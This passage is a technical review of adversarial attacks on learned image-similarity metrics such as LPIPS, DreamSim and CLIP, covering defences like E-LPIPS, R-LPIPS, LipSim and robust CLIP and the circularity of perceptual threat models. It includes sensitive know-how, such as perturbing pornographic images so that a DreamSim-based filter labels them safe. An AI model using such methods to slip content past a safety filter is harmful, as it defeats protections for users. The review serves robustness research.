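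Kettunen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results of either attack. In the second attack, they used a small L2 distance as a proxy for visual similarity. This is risky in general, as the misread digits in Sharif and colleagues' experiment showed, but the changes in Kettunen and colleagues' published examples are hard to see.

LPIPS also missed differences when the search was not steered towards another picture. One experiment started with ten copies of an image, each with different random noise, and searched for the image with the smallest total squared LPIPS distance to all ten. The result looked less like the ten copies than their plain pixel average did, although one would expect it to look like another noisy copy. The same thing happened with ten slightly shifted copies.

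### Why LPIPS has both weaknesses

LPIPS is extremely sensitive to some patterns of pixel change and almost blind to others. Kettunen and colleagues measured this by looking at how the distance grows when a small change v is added to an image x:

d(x, x + v) ≈ ½ vᵀHv

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the distance curves in every direction. The formula has no first-order term because the distance has its minimum, zero, at v = 0. For the squared form of LPIPS, which they used, H is twice the matrix JᵀJ from the PPGD attack, with the channel weights included in J.

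Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of pixel changes, and its eigenvalue λ gives the metric's sensitivity to that pattern. A step of L2 length t along an eigenvector produces a distance of ½λt². Two steps along different eigenvectors therefore produce the same distance when λ₁t₁² = λ₂t₂², which gives:

t₂ / t₁ = √(λ₁ / λ₂)

For LPIPS, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest was about 112 million. A step in the least sensitive direction can therefore be about 10,600 times (the square root of that ratio) as long as one in the most sensitive direction and produce the same LPIPS distance, so LPIPS can understate visible changes in insensitive directions and overstate imperceptible ones in sensitive directions.

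These numbers are estimates because H, like JᵀJ, is too large to compute in full. Kettunen and colleagues used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H until it lines up with an extreme direction, and averaged the results over ten images. The largest eigenvalue, measured at 400 × 400 pixels, was 4,540 times the mean eigenvalue. They measured the smallest eigenvalue and the ratio of 112 million on 64 × 64 images, so the ratio may differ at full size. The distribution was heavily skewed, with many eigenvalues close to zero, which suggests that LPIPS barely responds to changes in many directions.

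The figure of 10,600 also applies only to changes small enough for the second-order formula to be accurate. If the step in the sensitive direction has an L2 length of 0.001, the matching step in the insensitive direction is 10.6 long, which may be far too large. The first attack, which reached 16 times the L2 distance of slight noise, is a better guide to what an attacker can achieve.

Human vision is unevenly sensitive too. People overlook faint noise in a patch of gravel but notice it in a clear sky. Uneven sensitivity in the metric becomes a problem when the metric and the viewer are sensitive to different patterns. The attacks can reveal this mismatch, but the eigenvalues alone can't, because they describe only the metric.

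### How often a small change reverses the metric's choice

Different metrics use different scales, so an increase in one can't be compared with an increase in another. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, avoided this problem by using the 2AFC test. They took 12,227 BAPPS questions on which all the human raters had chosen the same patch as closer to the reference. They then altered that patch slightly until the metric rated it further from the reference than the other patch.

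The table shows how often each of three attacks reversed the metric's choice, among the questions on which the metric had originally agreed with people. The first attack takes a single gradient step, changing each colour value by up to about 6/255. The second is projected gradient descent (PGD), with a limit of about 4/255. The third changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's outputs, not its gradients. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network that estimates image quality.

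| Metric | One gradient step | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 27% | 21% | 67% |

Ghildyal and Liu judged whether the changes were visible by looking at them and measuring the average pixel error, but they didn't test this on other people. This seems reasonable for PGD, since the typical change to a patch in the successful attacks on AlexNet-based LPIPS was only 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. The one-pixel results are more doubtful, because a single pixel of the wrong colour can stand out in a patch only 64 pixels wide.

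These reversals are evidence of false differences. The altered patch looks the same as the original, but its distance from the reference has grown. If the metric obeys the triangle inequality, as the square-root form of LPIPS does, the distance between the original and altered patches must be at least as large as that growth. A large increase from an invisible change therefore means that two patches that look the same are far apart under the metric.

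A reversal may also occur because the two patches were almost equally close to begin with. A small change can move an L2 distance only slightly, yet PGD reversed L2's ranking on 24% of the questions. LPIPS's 78% is much higher, but some of those reversals probably also involved nearly equal distances. Where AlexNet-based LPIPS's initial ranking differed from people's, its two distances were on average 0.024 apart, compared with 0.169 elsewhere, and PGD reversed 99% of its rankings.

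Results on two other datasets help to distinguish fragile metrics from questions that were close calls. On 5,220 questions about compressed pictures from a compression contest, PGD reversed nearly all of LPIPS's choices at 256 × 256 pixels, but also 99.5% of L2's, so this test is weak evidence that LPIPS itself is fragile. The best evidence in the paper comes from the other dataset, PieAPP, from which Ghildyal and Liu kept only the questions on which more than 85% of people preferred the same picture. At 256 × 256 pixels, PGD reversed 73% of LPIPS's choices on these questions, compared with 6% of L2's and 4% of DISTS's.

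Ghildyal and Liu also ran PGD in the opposite direction, altering the patch that everyone had judged to be further from the reference. The attack made AlexNet-based LPIPS assign this patch the smaller distance on 60% of the questions. This suggests that LPIPS missed visible differences, because the patch still looked like the worse match. However, the evidence is weaker than that from Kettunen and colleagues' first attack, because the patch's distance only had to fall below the other patch's and could still be large.

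### Attacks that carry over to other metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a defender uses, so Ghildyal and Liu tested whether attacks built against AlexNet-based LPIPS also fool other metrics. They first warped patches with StAdv, which reversed LPIPS's choice on 4,658 questions. After they discarded every patch with a large pixel error or a change they could see, 2,726 were left. They tested the other metrics on these patches warped by StAdv, altered by 20 steps of PGD, and altered by both. The PIM metric in the table below was trained on successive video frames and tolerates small shifts.

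| Metric | Warp | PGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 21% | 26% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| DISTS | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| PIM | 31% | 33% | 39% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 35% | 43% |

The combined attack transferred best to the VGG version of LPIPS, which has the same design but a different network. It had much less effect on WaDIQaM-FR, which Ghildyal and Liu rank among the most robust metrics in this test. But PGD reversed nearly all of WaDIQaM-FR's choices when aimed at it directly, so a metric's resistance to attacks made against another metric is a poor guide to its resistance to an attacker who has its gradients.

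Attacks transferred much less on PieAPP. They reversed 11% of the choices made by VGG-based LPIPS and fewer than 10% of those made by each other metric, including 4% for DISTS and 0.4% for L2. An attacker without access to the metric can therefore reverse close comparisons fairly often but rarely reverse clear ones.

### Stronger attacks on LPIPS

Later tests on BAPPS give very different impressions of how easily LPIPS fails. In *R-LPIPS*, PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255 lowered the metric's agreement with people by up to 15 points, from 83.5% to 68.4% on distortions made by neural networks. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, used the same limit but a wider range of attacks, and LPIPS did far worse:

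| Attack | LPIPS accuracy on BAPPS |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2% |
| Square Attack (uses only the metric's outputs) | 51.1% |
| One gradient step | 26.0% |
| AutoAttack | 13.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner (a gradient attack) | 10.2% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the last three attacks made LPIPS choose the wrong patch most of the time. Training and scoring may differ between the two papers, but the most likely reason for the gap is that the PGD attack in *R-LPIPS* was weak.

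Gushchin and colleagues also attacked LPIPS on KADID-10k, a collection of damaged photographs with human quality ratings. The attacker tried to reduce the LPIPS distance between a damaged photograph and its original. AutoAttack lowered the rank correlation between LPIPS and the human ratings from 0.89 to 0.24. This is a missed difference, because the damage remained visible while the distance shrank.

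*R-LPIPS* also searches directly for false differences. The attack changed each ImageNet-100 validation photograph by at most 0.05 per colour value, pushing its activations as far as possible from those of the original. Nearly all the photographs ended up at an LPIPS distance above 0.5. The paper calls the changes nearly imperceptible. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 13/255, and people in Laidlaw and colleagues' crowd study already noticed many L∞ changes at 8/255. The paper also treats 0.5 as the distance above which people can see a difference, although the crowd study established no such threshold. The experiment shows that a modest pixel change can raise LPIPS a great deal, but it is weaker evidence of false differences than the paper suggests.

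### DreamSim and CLIP

DreamSim agrees with people far more often than LPIPS does on NIGHTS, but it is no harder to attack. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, altered the reference picture in each NIGHTS question and left the two candidates alone. They tested DreamSim and single-network versions of it, with these results:

| Metric | No attack | L2 change of 0.5 | L2 change of 1 | L2 change of 2 |
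|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |
| DreamSim (all three) | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |

In a 224 × 224 photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 2 amounts to only about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value. It was still enough to make DreamSim wrong on 99% of the questions. DreamSim combines three networks, which improved its agreement with people on unaltered pictures, but under attack it did worse than either OpenCLIP or DINO alone. One plausible reason is that an attacker can concentrate on CLIP, the weakest of the three.

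These reversals, like most of Ghildyal and Liu's, are signs of false differences, since the altered reference still looks the same. Ghazanfari and colleagues then measured the error directly on 500 ImageNet photographs. With an L2 change of at most 1, they raised the average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6. In their examples, pictures of quite different subjects are about that far apart. This is much clearer evidence than the corresponding experiment in *R-LPIPS* because the pixel changes were much smaller.

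Croce and colleagues found that metrics in the same family can also miss differences between images. They built a simple filter for pornographic images that gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled ones. With DreamSim as the distance, the filter recognised 95.6% of the pornographic images. They then altered these images by up to 8/255 to bring them closer to 16 harmless pictures, none of which were in the filter's collection. After the change, the filter recognised only 5.4% of them and labelled 84% as safe. For each image labelled safe, the nearest neighbour under DreamSim was a picture that no viewer would confuse with it.

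Their most extreme example uses only CLIP. They started with a noisy grey image and changed its pixels until CLIP's output for it closely matched CLIP's output for a chosen photograph. The result still looked like noise, with no recognisable trace of the photograph, but a CLIP-based distance would put the two close together.

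## Can a similarity metric be made robust?

Researchers have made learned metrics much harder to fool, but under attack even the best still fail on most comparisons between finely distorted patches. Researchers have tried averaging the distance over random versions of the images, training the metric on attacked images, building it from a network that cannot amplify small changes, and retraining a large vision network to be insensitive to small changes.

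### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues proposed a repair in the same paper that attacked LPIPS. Their metric, E-LPIPS (the E stands for "ensembled"), applies the same random transformation T to both images, computes the LPIPS distance between the results, and averages over many choices of T:

d_E(x, y) = E over T of [ d(T(x), T(y)) ]

Each transformation combines a shift of up to seven pixels, flips, a reordering of the colour channels, a random dimming of each channel, and shrinking by a factor of up to eight. A change that LPIPS overlooks in one version of an image may show up in another, so an attacker has to find a change that it overlooks in nearly all of them.

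Kettunen and colleagues also altered the network, a version of VGG. E-LPIPS compares activations at every convolutional layer and includes the raw pixels, which LPIPS leaves out. The original network keeps only the largest activation in each small region. An attacker can freely alter the activations it discards, so E-LPIPS takes the average instead. It also uses dropout, switching off a random 1% of activations each time it runs.

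They then repeated both attacks, computing gradients through the random transformations so that the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. The search for missed differences had reached 16.2 times the L2 distance of slight noise against the VGG version of LPIPS, but reached only 3.0 times that distance against E-LPIPS. The multiple fell with each addition to the metric, from 16.3 to 14.5 with the new layers and averaging, then to 10.8 with shifts and flips, 6.3 with colour changes, 4.6 with shrinking and 3.0 with dropout.

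When an attack searched for near-copies that the metric would rate as different, it reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs with E-LPIPS, down from 3.12 times with LPIPS. That distance is still large for a near-copy, although Kettunen and colleagues report that the changes needed to fool E-LPIPS were easier to see.

E-LPIPS is also more evenly sensitive across directions than LPIPS. The ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest was about 25,600, compared with 112 million for LPIPS. For the same small E-LPIPS distance, a step in the least sensitive direction can therefore be about 160 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction. For LPIPS, it can be about 10,600 times as long. The E-LPIPS ratio was measured on a weakened version with no dropout and 256 fixed transformations. Larger ensembles gave better results, so the full metric may do better.

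E-LPIPS still agreed with people about as well as LPIPS did, scoring 69.16% on BAPPS, between the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS. However, it takes more computing time. One evaluation takes only about 10% longer than LPIPS with VGG, but Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance.

The result is surprising because random transformations had already failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that a classifier is easier to attack because the attacker only has to change its output layer, while an attack on the metric has to control the activations in every layer. They base this on preliminary studies and claim no theoretical guarantee. The argument best fits attacks that hide a difference, which must change the picture while keeping all the activations close to their original values. An attack that creates a false difference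 only has to move some activations a long way. Yet E-LPIPS weakened both attacks about fivefold, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

*R-LPIPS* objects that ensembles are known to be a poor defence, but it does not test E-LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu did test it, using images they had made to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS:

| Metric | Warp | PGD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 35% | 43% |
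| E-LPIPS | 21% | 26% | 33% |

E-LPIPS reversed its choice less often than VGG-based LPIPS under PGD, but more often when the attack only warped the image. Some of the E-LPIPS reversals may be sampling noise, since E-LPIPS averages distances over random transformations and its result can vary between runs.

Resistance to transferred attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Ghildyal and Liu designed ST-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS, to tolerate small shifts. The combined attack reversed only 13% of its choices when it was built on AlexNet. When they aimed PGD directly at ST-LPIPS on 64 × 64 PieAPP pictures, the attack reversed 82% of its choices, almost as many as for LPIPS (85%). No later published attack appears to use E-LPIPS's own gradients, so the evidence for its robustness is still the tests in the original paper.

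### Training the metric on attacked images

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the stage at which LPIPS learns its channel weights from human choices. For a reference patch x and two distorted versions x₀ and x₁, the training solves:

min over w, θ of max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(d(x, x₀ + δ), d(x, x₁)), h)

Here w stands for the channel weights used in d, h for the recorded human preference, and g for LPIPS's auxiliary network with weights θ. The attack δ alters only one of the two distorted patches. AlexNet stays fixed, so training can reduce the weights of channels that an attacker exploits but cannot make any channel more stable.

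The gain was small even in the paper's own tests. Averaged over the six kinds of BAPPS distortion, R-LPIPS scored 69.2% and LPIPS 69.8% without an attack. When PGD changed one distorted patch by up to 8/255, R-LPIPS scored 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%.

Croce and colleagues later used a stronger version of PGD with half that limit, and R-LPIPS's accuracy fell to 7.0%, far below chance. Their set-up also differed in that they altered the reference patch and enlarged it to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives the attacker more values to change.

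*R-LPIPS* also uses the new metric as the limit in Laidlaw and colleagues' two attacks. It tests PAT-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a bound of 0.5 in both metrics. The table shows their accuracy under attack:

| Classifier | PPGD within LPIPS | PPGD within R-LPIPS | LPA within LPIPS | LPA within R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT, bounded by AlexNet | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

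The paper concludes that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks. But the two metrics have different weights, so a distance of 0.5 may represent different amounts of change in each. If training halved every channel weight, the metric would still rank all pairs of images the same way and g could adjust to the smaller distances, but a bound of 0.5 would allow larger changes. The lower accuracy may therefore come partly or wholly from a looser bound. The paper describes the changes as invisible and shows examples, but a fair comparison would need bounds at which people notice the changes equally often.

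The same problem affects the paper's evidence that R-LPIPS resists false differences. Under L∞ changes of up to 0.05, R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself. A reader cannot tell whether those distances are small without knowing the R-LPIPS distances between visibly different photographs. Kettunen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each metric's distances by its average distance between different photographs.

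### A distance with a certificate

Adversarial training protects only against attacks found during training. To get a guarantee, Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output (the embedding) moves by at most r when the input image changes by an L2 distance of r.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in certificates, points out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has some limit L on how much it can stretch a change in its input. The hard part is finding L and getting certificates large enough to be useful. All three of DreamSim's networks contain attention layers, so the survey's claim does not cover them.

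Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore trained a new network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet photographs, a process called distillation, and then trained it on the human choices in NIGHTS. The network has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, each 1-Lipschitz by design, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz too.

LipSim scales each embedding to length 1. This step could enlarge a change if the embedding were shorter than 1, so the metric declines to answer in such cases, but none occurred on NIGHTS. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which for unit vectors is:

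d(x, y) = 1 − f(x) · f(y)

The certificate for a two-alternative choice follows in three steps. Suppose that the metric places picture a closer to the reference x than picture b. Its lead is:

M = d(x, b) − d(x, a) = f(x) · (f(a) − f(b))

An attacker who adds δ to the reference changes this lead by (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · (f(a) − f(b)). The first factor has length at most r, so the lead shrinks by at most r · ‖f(a) − f(b)‖. The choice cannot change as long as:

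r < M / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖

For example, if the lead is 0.12 and the two embeddings are 0.4 apart, no L2 change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the choice. Computing this bound requires no search or random sampling, unlike earlier certificates for perceptual metrics, which Ghazanfari and colleagues describe as loose and computationally demanding.

The table shows the share of NIGHTS choices that LipSim gets right, first without an attack and then with a proof that no L2 change up to the given size can alter the answer. The training margin is the lead that LipSim is trained to give the picture people chose.

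| Training margin | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

A larger margin improves the certificates but lowers ordinary agreement, and all three versions score more than 10 points below DreamSim's 96.2%. The certified changes are also tiny. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

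LipSim withstands larger changes in practice. With a margin of 0.2, it kept 72.2% accuracy under an L2 attack of size 2, while DreamSim fell to 0.9%. At size 3, LipSim kept 61.8% in a test by Ghazanfari and colleagues but 46.6% in one by Croce and colleagues. Without an attack, Croce and colleagues measured a somewhat higher score (88.5%) than Ghazanfari and colleagues did.

The guarantee covers only one of the two errors that matter for a threat model. For unit vectors, 1 minus the cosine equals half the squared distance between them, so an L2 change of size r puts the altered image at a LipSim distance of at most r²/2 from the original. This bound rules out large false differences for small pixel changes, but it does not rule out missed differences. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would also satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

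### Retraining the whole network

Croce and colleagues got much better scores by making existing vision networks robust and then using their embeddings to measure distance. Their main method, FARE, starts from a trained network φ₀ and adjusts a copy φ to solve:

min over φ of E [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

A copy of the original network is trained to give an attacked photograph the same embedding that the original gives the clean one. The training needs no labels or human similarity judgements, and two passes through ImageNet were enough. Croce and colleagues applied this method to several versions of CLIP and to DINO.

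They tested these and earlier metrics with the same gradient attack on the reference image. The L∞ limit was 4/255 and the L2 limit was 3:

| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L∞ | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim (margin 0.5) | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 5.8% |
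| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Robust DINO | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

This version of CLIP uses a ViT-B/32 image network. Its robust copy agreed with people more often than the original on both datasets, even without an attack. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, but Croce and colleagues suggest that here it suppresses features that carry little meaning and strengthens features that people also rely on, such as shape.

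The model doesn't seem to look robust just because the attack was weak. For a robust CLIP with a different architecture, ConvNeXt-B, accuracy stayed at 74.3% when the L∞ attack ran for 1,000 steps instead of 100, and a gradient-free attack found no further errors.

The robust training made CLIP less accurate on other tasks. Its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by matching them to class names fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, and its average accuracy over 13 other datasets fell from 70.4% to 53.8%.

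Robust accuracy on BAPPS is much lower than on NIGHTS, partly because many BAPPS comparisons are nearly tied. The best result, 30.2%, came from the ConvNeXt-B version after further training on NIGHTS. The robust ViT-B/32 model kept 36% accuracy on distortions made by neural networks but only 8% on deblurred patches, where it agrees with people much less often even without an attack. The low scores still matter because a perceptual threat model has to measure fine distortions like those in BAPPS.

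Croce and colleagues also found signs that robust CLIP misses fewer differences. In their test of a filter for pornographic images, the robust ConvNeXt-B version recognised 92.2% of the images before the attack and 75.0% after it, while DreamSim fell to 5.4%. When they used robust CLIP in the experiment that adjusts a noisy grey image to match a photograph, the result showed recognisable subjects, colours and small details such as text, instead of looking like noise.

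Some of these reconstructions were shifted slightly or flipped left to right. Croce and colleagues take this as a sign that the metric responds only to an image's meaning, as people do. This insensitivity helps when searching for similar pictures, but viewers can usually tell a photograph from its mirror image when they compare the two. A threat model built on this metric could therefore allow the flip as an imperceptible change.

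### Pixel norms one level up

Researchers adopted learned metrics to replace pixel norms, yet R-LPIPS, LipSim, and the robust CLIP and DINO metrics all use a pixel norm to define which changes should not affect the metric. R-LPIPS trains against L∞ or L2 changes, LipSim's certificate covers L2 changes, and FARE trains against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. E-LPIPS has no built-in pixel-norm limit, although Kettunen and colleagues tested it using L2 distance.

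Any threat model that bounds LipSim distance includes every image within some L2 distance of the original in pixel space. A change of L2 size r produces a LipSim distance of at most r²/2, so a bound of 0.125 allows every image within an L2 distance of 0.5, regardless of how it looks.

Using a pixel norm in the repairs is less of a problem than using it as the whole threat model, because the repairs assume only that small pixel changes are invisible, not that large ones are visible. That assumption is roughly right at an L∞ limit of 4/255, where people in the crowd study noticed 11% of the changes.

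Neither LipSim's certificate nor FARE's training covers slight warps or uniform recolouring, which can change pixel values by much more than either method accounts for. Croce and colleagues included L2 attacks as a stand-in for attacks not seen in training, but these are also pixel-norm attacks.

### Training a classifier within a robust metric

Ghildyal and Liu expect more accurate and robust metrics to lead to stronger defences as well, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that their attacks and defences work with other neural distances. If the metric missed fewer visible differences, less of the training would go to visibly altered images. Fewer false differences would also bring into the permitted set more of the faint pixel noise that LPIPS can place far from the original image. Such noise defeated the prototype classifier whose certificates covered only LPIPS distance.

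*R-LPIPS* proposed this kind of training in 2023, under the name R-PAT, but left it for future work. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have carried it out. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* cites R-LPIPS in its list of known attack types, but its own method is for updating a defence when new attacks appear.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses a robust metric built from the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but its purpose is to explain a classifier's decisions. It looks for meaningful changes to an image that would lead the classifier to a different answer.

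Computing time need not rule out training against E-LPIPS. Kettunen and colleagues found that one random transformation per step is generally enough when an optimiser follows the metric's gradient, and Fast-LPA, the attack used in PAT, never has to check the final distance precisely. Testing the finished classifier would take much longer, because checking that each attacked image lies within the bound would require hundreds of evaluations of the metric.

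## Is the threat model circular, and is there a way out?

The neural perceptual threat model uses one neural network to decide which attacks on another should count. Critics can call this circular on three separate grounds:

- *Attackers can fool the metric.* A network with known weaknesses defines what counts as an attack.
- *The metric and the classifier may share weaknesses.* Networks that learned from similar pictures may rely on similar features, so a test based on one may overlook the mistakes of the other.
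- *The same metric may train and score a defence.* A high score may then show that the classifier fits the metric, not that it agrees with people.

None of these makes the definition meaningless, because a fixed network and bound determine which images are permitted. The main issue is how much harm the metric's errors do.

### What each error does to a classifier

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) assigns the original image's label to every image the threat model permits. When the similarity metric misses a visible change, the threat model permits the altered images too. This does little harm if people can still recognise the object, because the label is still correct. But if the alteration changes the class, PAT trains the classifier to give the wrong label, and the robustness test counts the correct label as an error.

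Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Its true label is "bright" if a + b is greater than 1 and "dark" otherwise. The metric responds only to the first pixel:

d(x, x̃) = |a − ã|

The image (0.6, 0.9) is bright and the image (0.6, 0.1) is dark, but the distance between them is 0. With a bound of 0.1, the dark image is a permitted version of the bright one, so a classifier that labels both correctly fails the test.

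Suppose two classifiers label images whose pixel values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. One adds the pixel values and is always right. The other ignores the second pixel and labels an image "bright" when the first pixel, a, is greater than 0.5.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both pixels | 100% | 0% |
| Uses only the first pixel | 75% | 64% |

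An attacker can always change the perfect classifier's answer by setting the second pixel to 0 or 1. The true label changes too, so the new answer is still correct, but the test counts it as a failure. Training for robust accuracy would therefore favour the worse classifier.

A false difference, by contrast, leaves an invisible attack outside the permitted set. Suppose the metric multiplies changes to the first pixel by ten, and people cannot see a change of 0.02 there. The metric gives that change a distance of 0.2, which is over the bound. A classifier could give the wrong answer after every such change and still have perfect robust accuracy. The prototype classifier with LPIPS certificates came close to this, with 2% accuracy under L∞ changes of 4/255.

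Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS and found images that looked nothing like the original but were as close to it in LPIPS distance as a slightly noisy copy. Two images can therefore be close in LPIPS distance and still belong to different classes.

### Excessive invariance

Tramèr and colleagues call a classifier excessively invariant if its prediction stays the same when the true class changes. If a bound on any distance, including a learned one, is loose enough to allow such a change, a classifier that is robust within that bound must make this mistake. In the two-pixel example, changing the second pixel adds nothing to the distance, so no bound is tight enough to rule out a change of class.

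Experiments on MNIST digits suggest that robust training makes the problem worse. The experiments used digits that people read differently after an L∞ change of 0.3. An undefended network's label matched people's new reading on 33% of them, while the label from a network trained to resist changes of that size matched on none. The number of digits was small, but the pattern held across other defences.

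The invariance also extended beyond the training bound. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more. Robustness did not extend this way, and the network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under attacks of that size but only 7% at 0.4.

An ordinary test set may not reveal any of this. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a model in which one feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. Another feature, equal to +1 or −1, happens to have the same sign on, say, 99% of the images in the dataset. An L∞ change of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the smaller feature but not the larger one, so robust training favours the larger one. A classifier that uses only the larger feature has 99% robust accuracy, yet an attacker can change the true label of any image, by reversing the smaller feature, without changing the classifier's output.

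In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives L∞ noise of 0.4, but it does not make a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues reduced networks' reliance on such features by adding small rotations and shifts to the training. At large bounds, the resulting networks still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

These experiments used pixel norms, so they do not show that PAT has the same effect, but there is reason to suspect it does. PAT's attack looks for images with a high loss under the original label. If a permitted image of a 3 has really become a 5, a classifier that correctly answers "5" has a high loss under the label "3", so the attack tends to select the images that should not be in the set. The crowd study cannot show whether this happens, because participants said whether two images differed, not what the images showed. Asking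 people to label PAT's training images would be a more direct test.

### When the classifier supplies the distance

The charge of circularity is most serious for self-bounded attacks, in which the classifier's own activations define the limit. Let m(x) be the classifier's margin, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. The classifier is right when m(x) is positive. Suppose the margin depends on the image only through φ(x), the vector of activations that LPIPS compares. Suppose also that the margin is L-Lipschitz in φ, meaning that it never changes by more than L times the distance between two such vectors. Then for every permitted image x̃:

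m(x̃) ≥ m(x) − L · ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ ≥ m(x) − Lε

If m(x) is greater than Lε, no permitted image can fool the classifier. For example, with L = 4 and ε = 0.25, every image with a margin above 1 is safe. This proof doesn't depend on human vision, so it would hold even if φ ignored half of the picture. Robust accuracy would then measure the classifier's consistency with itself more than its agreement with people.

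A ResNet-50 nearly meets these conditions. It averages its last activations over all positions and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the averages. If LPIPS compared the raw activations, the margin would depend only on φ, and L would be at most the largest distance between the correct class's weights and those of another class.

LPIPS breaks this link because its normalisation makes activations such as (3, 4) and (6, 8) identical. A classifier that outputs "bird" when the two activations sum to more than 10 would label them differently, because their sums are 7 and 14. A self-bounded attack could therefore succeed at a distance of 0, and no value of L would make the proof work.

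Normalisation also prevents a classifier from shrinking its permitted set just by multiplying all its activations by ten. The classifier could still shrink the set by making the proportions between channels more sensitive to small changes.

Self-bounded attacks are not guaranteed to fail, and some succeeded in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Attacks bounded by AlexNet did far more damage, but the two bounds use different scales, so we can't tell how much the classifier benefited from being used to set the limit. A fairer test would set the two bounds so that people notice the permitted changes equally often.

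### Does a separate network help?

An external network with fixed weights solves one problem completely, because the classifier can no longer alter the limit during training. It does not guarantee that the two networks have different weaknesses. Shared weaknesses can hide a failure in two ways:

- *Neither network responds to a visible change that alters the class.* The classifier keeps its old answer, which is now wrong, and the test counts it as correct.
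- *Both networks respond too strongly to an invisible change.* The classifier gives a wrong answer, but the metric puts the image outside the bound, so the test leaves it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues' AlexNet networks were not fully independent of the classifiers. For ImageNet-100, they used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the source of the classifiers' photographs. For CIFAR-10, they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 itself. The networks' and classifiers' weaknesses probably overlap only partly, however, because LPIPS depends on several layers, while a classifier's answer depends only on the last.

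Training and scoring with the same external network may also give a defence a home advantage. One pair of Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers offers a rough check. They chose the training bounds so that, for both classifiers, the average test attack was nearly 80% larger than the training bound. The PPGD and LPA columns use AlexNet for the distance, and the last column uses four attacks defined without LPIPS:

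| Network supplying the distance in training | PPGD | LPA | Union of the four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 13.1% | 2.1% | 21.9% |
| AlexNet | 17.8% | 4.9% | 16.7% |

The classifier trained with AlexNet did better when AlexNet also set the test's limit, and worse on the independent attacks. This is consistent with an advantage from using the same network in training and testing, but one pair of classifiers with small differences is weak evidence. On ImageNet-100, training with AlexNet gave no such advantage under LPA (1.6% accuracy, against 2.4% for self-bounded training), but both scores were too close to zero for a useful comparison.

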